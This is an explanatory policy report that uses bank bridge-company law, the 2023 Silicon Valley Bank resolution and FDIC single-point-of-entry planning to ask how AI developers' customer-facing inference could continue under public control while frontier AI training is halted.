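# Bridge companies for keeping safe AI services running while dangerous AI work is halted

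## What a bridge company is and what an AI halt would stop

A bridge company is a temporary company, controlled by public authorities, that takes over chosen parts of a failed firm and serves the customers until the authorities sell or close those parts. The idea comes from banking. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, for example, a bridge bank took over and kept serving its customers.

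An AI halt is an ordered or voluntary stop to some or all work on the most capable AI models. Halts became a serious topic in 2026, and they raise a problem that bank regulators would recognize. The companies that build the most capable models also sell access to finished models, which hospitals, software firms and government offices use in their daily work. If a halt shut down a whole company, those customers would lose a service that may have had nothing to do with the danger.

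Firm numbers on this dependence are hard to find. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for failed banks and AI companies from the US think tank New Consensus, counts it as a catastrophe if hospitals, energy grids or government agencies suddenly lose an AI provider, but it has no figures for how many of them rely on one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial firms, gives a more concrete but hypothetical example of a firm that uses one outside model for its customer-service assistant, several staff tools and reading new customers' documents. The firm might manage without any one of these, but if the provider fails, it loses all of them at once.

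Contracts give little protection to a firm that loses its AI service. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for businesses, quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend service when the law prohibits providing it and exclude liability for the customer's resulting losses.

### Why authorities do not simply close a bank

A bank lends out most of its deposits. If enough loans go bad, the bank owes more than it owns, and the authority that licensed it closes it. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, then normally becomes the receiver. Receivership is legal control of a failed firm by an official who sells its assets and pays its creditors. The FDIC compares the job to that of a bankruptcy trustee, with special powers that Congress added to speed up the work. Resolution is the wider process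 by which public authorities handle a failed bank or financial company outside ordinary bankruptcy.

The crudest way to resolve a failed bank is a payoff. As FDIC's *Deposit Payoffs* describes it, customers receive their insured deposits in full, and anyone with more than the insured amount gets a certificate, which is a claim on whatever the receiver can raise by selling the bank's assets. The insurance limit is $250,000. A payoff can hurt customers who had no part in the bank's bad loans. A company with 60 employees and $2 million in one account gets $250,000 quickly and a certificate for the other $1.75 million, which it cannot use to pay wages. A builder halfway through a project loses the credit line that was paying for materials.

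The authorities usually try to put the useful business under a new owner. The most common method, according to the FDIC, is a purchase and assumption, in which a healthy bank buys some or all of the failed bank's assets and takes on some or all of its debts, including every insured deposit. This disrupts communities less than a payoff does. A transfer list sets out which assets, contracts, staff and debts go to the new owner. Everything else stays in the receivership.

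FDIC's *The Resolutions Process* argues that resolving a failed bank quickly matters to the local community when the bank is small and to the national economy when it is very large. A buyer is not always ready in time, so the FDIC can use a bridge bank. Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Bridge Banks in FDIC Receiverships* (2023) defines this as a temporary national bank that serves customers under FDIC supervision while the FDIC finds a buyer or moves to liquidation. Its charter comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that licenses national banks. Here too, a transfer list determines what moves to the new bank. Typically the deposits, branches, staff and sound loans move, while shareholders and many bondholders take the losses, keeping only a claim on what remains.

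Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides an equivalent for large financial groups, the bridge financial company, which has less of a track record. Zhang (2026) observes in the *Iowa Law Review* that in the panic of March 2023, nobody seemed to bother with the powers Congress had created for winding up giant firms.

The idea also exists outside finance. Britain's special administration regimes are insolvency procedures designed to keep an essential service going when its provider fails. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) cites Railtrack, which ran the rail network, and the energy supplier Bulb as cases where the regimes proved useful, and criticizes them for leaving out digital infrastructure without good reason. A hospital that relies on an AI provider has no legal route to continued service like the one British households have when their electricity supplier collapses.

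### The parts of an AI developer

A transfer list for an AI developer would have to name the developer's parts. A large AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it.

Two kinds of training produce a model's weights. In pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of chips working together. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty computer program, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Frontier training means using these methods to build or improve the most capable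 models.

Inference means running a finished model, which is what customers pay for. The weights stay fixed while chips compute an answer to each request, piece by piece. A business that serves a model also has contracts, billing, servers that accept requests, filters that block misuse, and staff who deal with faults and abuse.

Training changes a model's weights and inference does not, but inside a company the two share equipment and people. A cluster, meaning thousands of chips wired together in a data center, can train a model one week and answer customers the next. Reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce its attempts before anything can score them. Developers also run their own models to write code and carry out experiments for the next model. This is technically inference, but it is also frontier development, and a halt that allowed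 inference without specifying whose would let it continue.

The useful distinction is therefore between external inference, which means running models for outside customers, and everything a developer runs for its own research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy options from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses this distinction. In its simplest option, the government requires developers to use all their computing power for external inference, effectively pausing frontier training while still serving customers.

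How well an inspector could check this is less certain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), monitoring can now distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, but the patterns may become more alike as the two kinds of work converge. The paper also points out that a model can do harder things, with no change to its weights, when it gets more computing power per answer, although regulators have assumed that dangerous abilities arise mainly in training. A company that only served customers could therefore still make its product somewhat more capable.

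A halt may also cover the product itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites the definition of "full shutdown" in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The definition covers the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative the developer controls. After a stop that broad, a bridge company could run only models outside the order, so customers would need to move to an older or weaker fallback model. Such a stop is plausible. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, though Lawfare reports that the government has since lifted them. If a halt covered only frontier training, every model already on sale could go on the transfer list.

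### Why halts are under discussion in 2026

Most of the argument about a halt concerns AI that does AI research. If models can do the work of improving models, each generation could speed up the next, and developers might lose the time they need to understand what they have built. In early June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a global pause in AI development and drew a comparison to nuclear arms. Philstar (2026) expected the proposal to struggle because US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown would give China a decisive advantage.

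On July 28, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They argue that industry and government may need a way to gain time, but that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

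The letter carried weight because its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, along with Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at launch in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison had reported 1,324 by August 2. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

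The letter's signatories want the means to slow down but do not call for a halt. They also do not discuss what would happen to customers during one, which is understandable in a statement of a few paragraphs but leaves a gap in the plan.

In August OpenAI paused part of its frontier development while its products stayed on sale. Pachocki then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his post. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to agree on a shared framework for pacing, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

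### Existing proposals

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proposal for a bridge company triggered by a safety halt. The closest is the New Consensus plan, which would create a Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or "FDIC-Tech", with power to seize an insolvent AI company, remove its managers and operate it as a "bridge entity". A council of agency heads would designate the companies in advance, considering whether health care, energy, finance or government depended on them and whether customers had alternatives. Industry would pay, partly through a tax on high-end chips and large training runs.

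Up to this point the plan is bank resolution with computing in place of deposits. But insolvency triggers it, and it aims to save nearly everything. FDIC-Tech could forbid a failing company to delete its weights and could override "kill switches" in its contracts. The plan would also rule out mass layoffs. A failed frontier laboratory would become a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would go on developing models, with more attention to safety and no pressure to release products. Several of these powers would hinder a halt meant to deal with weights that were themselves dangerous.

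Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, also start from financial failure. They would split each company in two, with product innovation under public management like a national laboratory and computing operations run like a water or power utility. A halt would need a different split, because their utility would presumably supply computing power for training as well as for customers, and their laboratory would continue to build new models. Schneier and Sanders would, however, ration training according to its cost and public benefit.

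An AI bridge company for a halt therefore has to combine existing parts. The receiver and the transfer list come from bank law, and the line between external inference and research comes from the pacing proposals. Whether these parts fit together depends on two questions, and bank failures, a contaminated factory and the AI industry's stoppages of 2026 offer some evidence on them.

It is unclear whether anybody can separate an AI developer's safe work from its dangerous work. The people who divide up a failed bank consider what its assets are worth and which services customers need, and a mistake costs money. People dividing up an AI developer would have to sort its parts by danger, and a mistake may be permanent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI developers, lists older forms of oversight and where each one fails for frontier AI. Bank supervision stops at national borders,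 and product recalls fail because nobody can recall model weights once they have spread.

The other question is whether a tool for keeping a business running suits a policy meant to stop part of it. A bridge bank succeeds when customers barely notice the failure and a buyer gets a working business. An AI bridge company that kept the weights, engineers and chips together, and earned money from them, would preserve most of what a developer needs to start training again. That may be what everyone wants for a pause of a few weeks. But if the halt has to last for years, having all of this ready is a constant temptation to end it early.

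## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: a bridge bank at work

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), of Santa Clara, California, held the cash of technology start-ups and lent to them and their investors. Its collapse in March 2023 was the third-largest bank failure in US history. The FDIC then ran it as a bridge bank for two weeks, and customers could use their accounts and credit lines throughout. Even so, more than half of the deposits had left by the time a buyer took over.

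### The power to open a bridge bank

The FDIC's authority comes from the U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds* section (12 U.S.C. 1821), which uses the name "bridge depository institution." The FDIC may organize one when an insured bank has failed, or earlier if it expects a failure. The bridge can get its charter only if the FDIC's board has made at least one of these findings:

- running the bridge will cost no more than liquidating the bank and paying its insured accounts;
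- the community needs the bank to stay open in order to have adequate banking services;
- keeping the bank open is in the best interest of its depositors or the public.

Since any one of them is enough, a bridge can be lawful without being cheap.

The FDIC appoints the bridge bank's five to ten directors, can remove them, and has to approve the chief executive. The usual capital requirements do not apply, so the FDIC doesn't have to put up any capital and can supply operating money instead. The bridge bank cannot merge or issue shares without the FDIC's approval, but it is not legally a government agency, and its staff do not become federal employees.

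As receiver, the FDIC can also transfer whichever deposits, other debts and assets it thinks appropriate, add more after the bridge opens, or divide one failed bank among several bridges. These transfers need no further approval under federal or state law and no consent from the people whose contracts move. Congress did state that, particularly for farmers, small businesses and households, it intends the FDIC to keep honoring the failed bank's commitments to creditworthy customers and to avoid cutting off well-secured loans that borrowers are repaying on schedule.

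A bridge bank's term is two years, which the FDIC's board can extend by one year up to three times, for a maximum of five. A merger or sale ends it sooner. If neither happens in time, the FDIC must dissolve the bridge bank and liquidate what is left. These rules apply only to insured banks, since financial groups have a separate regime.

### The cost rule and its exception

A different part of the law limits what the FDIC may spend. Since 1991 the FDIC has had to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs least to its Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay for through regular charges. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) traces this rule to the banking crisis of the 1980s, when regulators often let troubled banks stay open and in many cases the losses grew until the banks closed anyway.

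The rule matters most to customers with deposits above the insurance limit. The FDIC can cover them in full only if doing so is the cheapest option, for instance because a buyer will pay well for the whole customer base. Most of SVB's deposits were above the limit.

Congress allowed one exception, for systemic risk, a danger to the financial system as a whole. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the FDIC's action would avoid or reduce the harm. Banks repay any loss through a special charge. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the decision afterwards.

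Officials have used the exception six times. The first five were in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, and none involved a bank in receivership. For example, officials used it to support Citigroup while it stayed open and to guarantee the debts of healthy banks. In 2010 Congress restricted the exception to receiverships. The sixth use, in 2023, was the first for what the Congressional Research Service regards as the exception's original purpose, resolving a failed bank.

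### From the run to the sale

SVB had tried to raise its profits by investing heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. Rising interest rates then caused losses of at least $4.52 billion on these investments (Stempel, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, 2026). On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Its customers were unusually likely to panic together, since many of them worked in the same industry and shared the same investors. On Thursday they tried to withdraw $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr told lawmakers that the bank expected another $100 billion to leave on Friday (Axios, *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing*, 2023). Together, these withdrawals would have equaled about four-fifths of SVB's deposits at the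 end of 2022.

On Friday, March 10, California's bank regulator closed SVB and the FDIC became receiver. The FDIC prefers to have a buyer ready by this point. Its *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of its history of the 2008 crisis, describes how it looks for one before a bank fails, so that the closure, receivership and sale can all happen on the same day. Arranging a sale typically takes 90 days, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDIC Finds Buyer for Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), but SVB was closed two days after its announcement.

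Without a buyer, the FDIC first chose a Deposit Insurance National Bank, as RegReport's *Silicon Valley Bank becomes first to close in '23* (2023) reported that day. Its main job is to take over the insured deposits and pay them on demand. It has no board, only an executive officer whom the FDIC appoints, and it does not lend, because it must keep its money in cash, government securities or deposits at other institutions. SVB's customers could expect up to $250,000 each by Monday, a part payment on the rest during the following week, and a certificate for whatever remained.

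The FDIC failed to find a buyer over the weekend. On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury Secretary invoked the systemic risk exception for SVB and for Signature Bank, a New York bank that state regulators closed that day. This allowed the FDIC to protect every depositor in full. FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) gives the legal basis for the decision.

On Monday, March 13, the FDIC dropped the payout bank and opened Silicon Valley Bridge Bank. It transferred all the deposits, insured and uninsured, along with substantially all the assets, and backdated the deposit transfer to Friday, according to a public letter from Silicon Valley Bridge Bank (2023). The FDIC named Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, to run the bank. It also restarted the auction.

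That took another two weeks. SVB's parent company filed for bankruptcy on March 17, according to a timeline from the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023). Two days later the FDIC found a buyer for most of Signature's bridge bank, and on March 20 it extended the bidding for SVB. On Sunday, March 26, it agreed to sell all of the SVB bridge bank's deposits and loans to First Citizens, a bank in Raleigh, North Carolina. The 17 branches began operating under First Citizens the next morning.

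### What kept working, and why

For a customer with an ordinary account, very little changed after Monday. Direct deposits and automatic payments kept working, and checks kept clearing, according to JD Supra's *FDIC Creates Silicon Valley Bridge Bank*. Payments in progress when the bank closed were to go through at the usual times, according to *Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Hunton. Mayopoulos, the new chief executive, wrote in *A message to our clients* that the bank was "conducting business as usual."

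Credit lines mattered as much as deposits, because many young companies pay their bills by drawing on loans they have already arranged. A payout bank would not have helped them. On March 14 the bridge confirmed that it would advance money under all of SVB's existing credit agreements. It was also making new loans and opening new accounts.

The bridge could do this because it had received nearly a whole bank. The loan records and accounts were in one place, and most of the people who understood them were still at work. The FDIC had offered SVB's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay, and it told customers with a loan in process to contact their current loan officer. The bridge also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, so it could meet large withdrawals without first selling the bonds that had caused the trouble.

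A less obvious risk was that suppliers would stop serving the bank. Banks depend on rented software, data services and office leases, and many commercial contracts let one side cancel if the other becomes insolvent. Federal bank law allows a receiver to enforce most contracts despite such clauses. On March 14 the FDIC (2023) told the banking industry that it had moved the failed bank's contracts to the bridge bank and vendors and counterparties were legally obliged to keep fulfilling them. In return, the bridge bank had to pay them on time.

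Derivatives and similar financial contracts follow a stricter timetable. The other party can cancel because of the failure only after 5 p.m. on the next business day, and it loses that right if the FDIC transfers the contract and gives notice before then. SVB closed on a Friday, so the deadline was Monday afternoon. The FDIC moved all of the bank's contracts of this kind to the bridge that day.

### What stayed behind

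SVB's shareholders and bondholders had mostly invested in its parent company, SVB Financial Group, which neither the FDIC nor First Citizens took over. Coverager's *First Citizens Bank to acquire Silicon Valley Bridge Bank* (2023) reproduces First Citizens' statement that it would acquire none of the parent's assets, shares or debt. The systemic risk exception did not protect these investors either.

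The parent tried to recover $1.71 billion that it had on deposit at its own bank. On August 28, 2026, after a 12-day trial, Judge Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in California, rejected the claim. She found that the parent had run the bank's investments through its own officers and so "must live with the consequences." Law360's *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim* explains that she set the deposit against more than $5 billion in losses from the parent's investment strategy. The FDIC can therefore keep the money (Williams 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). The agency is also suing 17 former executives and directors for billions of dollars, alleging gross negligence.

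First Citizens bought about $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion, according to the FDIC's announcement of March 26, 2023, *First Citizens Bank & Trust Company, Raleigh, NC, to Assume All Deposits*. Roughly $90 billion of securities and other assets stayed in the receivership for the FDIC to sell. The FDIC also gave First Citizens a line of credit and agreed to share future losses on the loans. The FDIC received rights worth up to $500 million if First Citizens' share price rose.

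### What the failure cost

The bank shrank at every stage:

| Date | Bank | Assets | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2022 | SVB, last year-end before the failure | $209 billion | $175 billion |
| March 10, 2023 | Silicon Valley Bridge Bank, opening position | $167 billion | $119 billion |
| March 26, 2023 | Portion that First Citizens took over | $110 billion | $56 billion |

The last fall in deposits was not all due to withdrawals, because a few deposits, such as the parent company's, did not pass to the buyer. The $110 billion of assets includes cash as well as the loans.

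The FDIC's estimates of the loss to the insurance fund have changed over time, and some cover SVB alone while others include Signature. On March 26, 2023, the FDIC put the cost of SVB at about $20 billion. By May 2023 its estimates were $16.1 billion for SVB and $2.4 billion for Signature, figures that Compliance Alliance also gives. As of March 31, 2024, it estimated $22.5 billion for the two banks together, including $19.2 billion from protecting uninsured depositors. Later asset sales went better than expected, and the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report* shows that it lowered the estimate in both 2024 and 2025.

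The latest estimate is $16.7 billion, as of September 30, 2025, and the Congressional Research Service was still using it in July 2026. It covers only the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at both banks. About 110 large banks have been paying it off in quarterly installments. The estimate counts the parent's $1.71 billion claim as a loss, so the total should drop to about $15 billion if the August ruling becomes final. The FDIC has promised to credit banks for any overpayment. It will know the exact cost only when the receiverships end.

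Most of this cost comes from the guarantee, not the bridge. The FDIC could have moved only the insured deposits to a bridge and left everyone else with certificates. That would have cost the fund much less, but it would have failed most of SVB's customers, who might then have pulled their money out of other banks. The Congressional Research Service says the guarantee may have prevented a wider run, but also points out that two mid-sized banks posed little risk on their own and that other banks might have coped. Large depositors are supposed to watch how much risk their bank is taking, and after 2023 they have less reason to do so.

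### Hill's case for selling over a weekend

Travis Hill, the FDIC's vice chairman in 2023 and now its head, thinks the bridge was a mistake. In April 2023 he argued that SVB lost value rapidly once it reopened because depositors withdrew money and customers took their business to other banks, according to Fox Business' *FDIC official says agency was slow to sell failed SVB*. He said the FDIC should have tried harder to sell SVB immediately, possibly with help from the White House. He also thought the switch to a bridge made potential buyers less confident, American Banker's *FDIC's Hill* reported.

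In an October 2025 speech, *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025) called this the "melting ice cube" problem. He also cited the California lender IndyMac, which failed in 2008. Depositors withdrew almost $3 billion from its government-run successor in the first two weeks.

A buyer pays more for a bank's customers than for its buildings or software. Customers who have just lived through a closure have good reason to move their accounts, and a temporary bank can't promise them that it will exist next year. Its staff also worry that it won't last. By this reasoning, a bridge bank's business will probably lose its value long before the two to five years that Congress allows run out.

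SVB supports Hill on the central fact, since its deposits fell by roughly $63 billion between the opening of the bridge and the sale. Fear of losing money can't explain much of that fall, because the government had already guaranteed ordinary depositors in full. Many customers had probably decided never again to keep everything in one bank. A sale on March 12 might have kept some of them, but it could not have changed that decision.

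It is much less clear whether a sale on March 12 was possible. Nobody had months to prepare, and bidders had a weekend to judge more than $200 billion of assets. Bidders who can't properly inspect a bank protect themselves by offering less. Hill himself calls the difference an "uncertainty premium" that the insurance fund ends up paying. American Banker's *FDIC resolution shift favors speed; critics warn of costs* reports the same concern from critics of his approach. So the $16.5 billion discount on SVB's loans, about 23%, doesn't measure what the bridge cost, because any buyer would have marked down some of the loans and there is no March 12 price to compare it with.

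First Republic, a bank of similar size to Silicon Valley Bank, failed on May 1, 2023, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day without using a bridge bank. Regulators had watched it struggle for seven weeks, but the FDIC still estimated a loss of about $13 billion. Hill also complains about the cost of borrowing from the Federal Reserve in the 2023 failures. The FDIC took on $273 billion of these loans, and a penalty rate of one percentage point alone cost the fund about $1 billion. But some of that debt was First Republic's, so a quick sale did not avoid the borrowing cost.

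The better argument for the bridge is that it replaced Friday's plan for a payout office, which would have made no loans, given uninsured depositors certificates, and left no business to sell a month later. The bridge kept the credit lines open, gave bidders two weeks to look at the loans, and ended in a sale of all the remaining deposits. Signature's bridge had a buyer within a week. A weekend sale would probably have been better for SVB, but no buyer came forward with a reasonable offer.

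Hill wants the FDIC to aim first for a weekend sale, but to be ready to run a bank for a short time if there is no buyer. Much of his program is meant to make a quick sale more likely. Banks should be able to give bidders an electronic file of their records at short notice, and the FDIC has a new model that compares the cost of bids in hours instead of days. The agency also plans to approve some nonbank investors before a bank fails.

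In April 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring large banks to write their failure plans around a bridge bank. In June 2026 it proposed removing more than half of the plans' required content and focusing on the practical information it would need in a failure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026) says the public had until August 31 to comment. The proposal concerns only the plans that banks file. The FDIC's power to open a bridge bank comes from Congress, so the agency could still open one if nobody bid for a failed bank over a weekend.

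## The plan for a giant bank: close the parent, keep the subsidiaries open

Almost all of Silicon Valley Bank's business sat inside one company, the bank itself, so the FDIC could take over the bank and leave its parent to a bankruptcy court. In the largest American banking groups, by contrast, a parent company controls hundreds or even thousands of other companies, called subsidiaries, by owning their shares. One may be an insured bank, another a securities dealer abroad, and another a company that runs the computers for the rest. The subsidiaries lend each other money and share staff, and a single line of business can run through several of them in different countries, so closing one could bring down the others.

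Before 2010 the FDIC had no authority over the parent of such a group, or over any subsidiary except an insured bank. In the 2008 crisis this left officials to choose between a bailout and a chaotic bankruptcy. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act allowed the FDIC to become receiver of other financial companies, but Congress did not specify how it should resolve them. The FDIC proposed a method called single point of entry in *Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) and explained it in more detail in *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024). Under this method, the FDIC closes only the parent company, and the operating subsidiaries stay open.

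This can work because a parent of this kind has hardly any customers of its own. It raises money from shareholders and bondholders and passes it to the subsidiaries by buying their shares and lending to them. Depositors, borrowers and trading partners deal with the subsidiaries. If the parent fails, its investors lose money, but depositors' accounts are with a subsidiary that is still open.

### The steps

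Bankruptcy remains the first choice for a failing group, and Title II is the backup. Using Title II requires approval from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary, as did the systemic risk exception that protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. If the group's largest American subsidiary is a securities dealer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) votes in place of the FDIC. The Secretary must find, among other things, that the company is failing or close to it, that no private rescue is available, and that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. The FDIC expects the choice between the two to depend largely on whether the group has enough cash to pay for its own orderly bankruptcy. If the company's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to decide whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily.

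The FDIC then becomes receiver of the parent, ideally late on a Friday afternoon, after American markets close, so that it has the weekend to work. It charters a bridge financial company, which takes the parent's place at the top of the group. The FDIC chooses the directors and the chief executive from candidates it has already vetted. Managers responsible for the failure must leave, and the FDIC can reclaim pay from senior executives who were substantially to blame. Almost everyone else keeps their job. The new managers run the group from day to day, and they must work out why it failed and write a plan for restructuring it. The FDIC keeps control of the largest decisions, such as selling a major business.

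Little has to be transferred, because the parent owns little besides its stakes in the subsidiaries. The bridge receives the subsidiaries' shares, the parent's loans to them, and the parent's cash and securities. It also takes on debts backed by collateral and bills from suppliers the group cannot do without. The parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors, who are mostly bondholders, are left with claims on the receivership. The FDIC needs nobody's consent for the transfer, as with a bridge bank. The subsidiaries keep their accounts, contracts and staff, and only their owner changes.

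By Monday the bridge holds nearly everything the parent owned and owes very little, but some of the subsidiaries may have suffered the losses that caused the failure. The bridge covers those losses mainly by canceling loans the parent had made to the subsidiaries. Each canceled loan leaves the subsidiary better off by the amount of the loan and the bridge worse off by the same amount. The loss then falls on the investors in the receivership, because they will receive only what the bridge turns out to be worth.

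A bridge bank normally ends in a sale, but the FDIC doubts that stock markets or competitors could quickly absorb a controlling stake in a giant group, so it plans to make the creditors the owners. Independent experts value the bridge company, and the FDIC's own advisers check the valuation. A successor company then issues new shares and bonds, which the receiver gives to creditors in place of the money the old parent owed them. The receiver covers its own expenses and any debt to the government first, then some wages, ordinary creditors, subordinated bondholders (who agreed to wait behind the others), the pay owed to senior executives, and finally the shareholders. Each creditor must receive at least as much as it would have in a bankruptcy liquidation.

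During the valuation, the bridge's managers sell, shrink or close businesses. The FDIC wants to end up with one or more successor companies that are small and simple enough to go through ordinary bankruptcy if they fail. The bridge's charter ends with the exchange, and the successor must agree to finish any remaining restructuring.

In 2013 the FDIC thought a bridge would be ready for the exchange within six to nine months. By 2024 it expected at least nine, since the successor needs audited accounts and must meet the usual legal requirements for issuing securities. The law allows a bridge up to five years, including extensions, the same as for a bridge bank. The receivership is limited to three years, with two possible one-year extensions and more time for unfinished lawsuits.

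### A worked example

Suppose a parent company owns shares worth 100 in its subsidiaries and has lent them another 120. It raised this money by issuing its own shares worth 100 and bonds worth 120. The subsidiaries then lose 130.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bridge cancels the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries' assets minus all their debts | 100 | −30 | 90 |
| Loans they owe to the parent or bridge | 120 | 120 | 0 |
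| Total | 220 | 90 | 90 |

After the loss, the subsidiaries owe 30 more than they own. Left alone, they would fail, and their depositors and trading partners might lose money. The bridge, which has taken over the parent's loans to them, cancels all 120. The subsidiaries are now worth 90 and can stay open.

Canceling the loans creates no new value and only changes who bears the loss. The bridge's subsidiaries are still worth 90 in total, and the old bondholders have claims of 120 in the receivership. They exchange these claims for shares worth 90, so they recover 75% of what the parent owed them. The old shareholders get nothing. Together the two groups have lost 130, the same amount the subsidiaries lost, and customers have lost nothing.

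In 2013 the FDIC published a more detailed example about an imaginary group, ABC Universal Holdings. Valuers estimate its losses at between $140 billion and $155 billion, and the FDIC uses the higher figure. Shareholders lose all of their $128 billion and subordinated bondholders all of their $15 billion. Ordinary bondholders lose $12 billion of the $120 billion that ABC owes them. For the other $108 billion, they receive $100 billion of shares and $8 billion of new bonds.

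But the estimate might be too pessimistic. If the true loss were $140 billion, the ordinary bondholders should have lost nothing, and the subordinated bondholders only $12 billion. The FDIC would also give the old investors options or similar rights to buy shares in the new company. These would become valuable if the company proved to be worth more than the experts thought, but lower-ranking investors would get nothing from them until the ordinary bondholders had recovered everything.

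The plan depends on the parent having enough investors to absorb the loss. If the subsidiaries in the first example had lost 230, they would still be 10 short after the bridge had canceled every loan. The FDIC would then have to put one or more of them into a separate receivership, and their customers could suffer. In *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, Wilmarth argues that a parent's shareholders and bondholders will not supply enough, which could lead to taxpayer-funded bailouts. The FDIC accepts that resources could run short in a severe failure, but considers single point of entry the most suitable strategy in a wide range of cases. They disagree about how large a giant bank's losses might be, and no American failure has yet settled the question.

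Single point of entry separates losses from operations, but it keeps safe and dangerous activities together. If a trading desk lost the 130 in the example, the bridge receives that desk along with the payment systems and the ordinary bank accounts, and all of them open on Monday morning. The FDIC says that the subsidiaries it moves to the bridge would include the source of the failure.

The FDIC can immediately start winding down a subsidiary that is neither critical nor valuable to the group. It also expects the restructuring to deal with the cause of the failure, but most of that happens over the following months, once the group is stable. This order suits a bank whose problem is a loss, because once the subsidiaries have enough capital again, the loss no longer threatens their customers and the managers can take their time closing the business that caused it.

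### Cash for the first weeks

A bridge could be worth far more than it owes and still run out of cash if depositors withdrew their money and lenders waited to see how the resolution went. Congress therefore created the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a line of credit from the Treasury that the FDIC can draw on as receiver. The FDIC can lend this money to the bridge or use it to guarantee private loans, but cannot use it to cover losses.

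For the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the failed group's total assets, or $200 billion for a group with $2 trillion of assets. To borrow more, or for longer, the FDIC must agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury. The limit then becomes 90% of the current value of the assets available to repay the loan. The interest rate is above the market rate to encourage the bridge to return to private lenders quickly.

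The government gets its money back after the receiver's expenses are paid but before the failed parent's other creditors. If the group's assets are not enough to repay it, the FDIC must collect the rest from other large financial companies, including bank groups with at least $50 billion of assets. The law protects taxpayers from any loss.

The FDIC acknowledged in 2013 that critics could still call this a bailout, but replied that the loans would be brief and secured, and that private investors would bear all the losses. This answers the charge that the public would pay for the failure, but not the concern about competition. If lenders expect the subsidiaries of giant groups to stay open with public credit behind them, they may charge those subsidiaries less interest than they charge smaller banks. The FDIC asked for public comments on this concern. It also warned that the subsidiaries'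 creditors, including uninsured depositors, could not be certain of protection.

### What has to be ready beforehand

A receiver cannot work out in one weekend how a group's thousands of companies fit together, so much of the strategy depends on work the banks do years in advance. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest groups to write "living wills", plans for how they could go through an ordinary bankruptcy without harming the financial system. If a group doesn't fix the obstacles its plan reveals, regulators can restrict its growth or make it sell businesses. By 2019 the eight American banks that international regulators class as globally important had all chosen single point of entry for these plans, so most of what they prepare for bankruptcy would also help the FDIC under Title II.

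**Debt at the parent.** Investors can absorb losses only if they have already put their money into the parent. Since 2017 the Federal Reserve has required the parents of these eight groups to keep a minimum amount of shares and long-term bonds outstanding. The bonds must be long-term because short-term lenders could withdraw their money before a failure. For similar reasons the parent may not borrow short-term from outsiders and may have very few derivatives of its own. Other giant banks may hold only limited amounts of these bonds, so that one bank's failure does not weaken the others.

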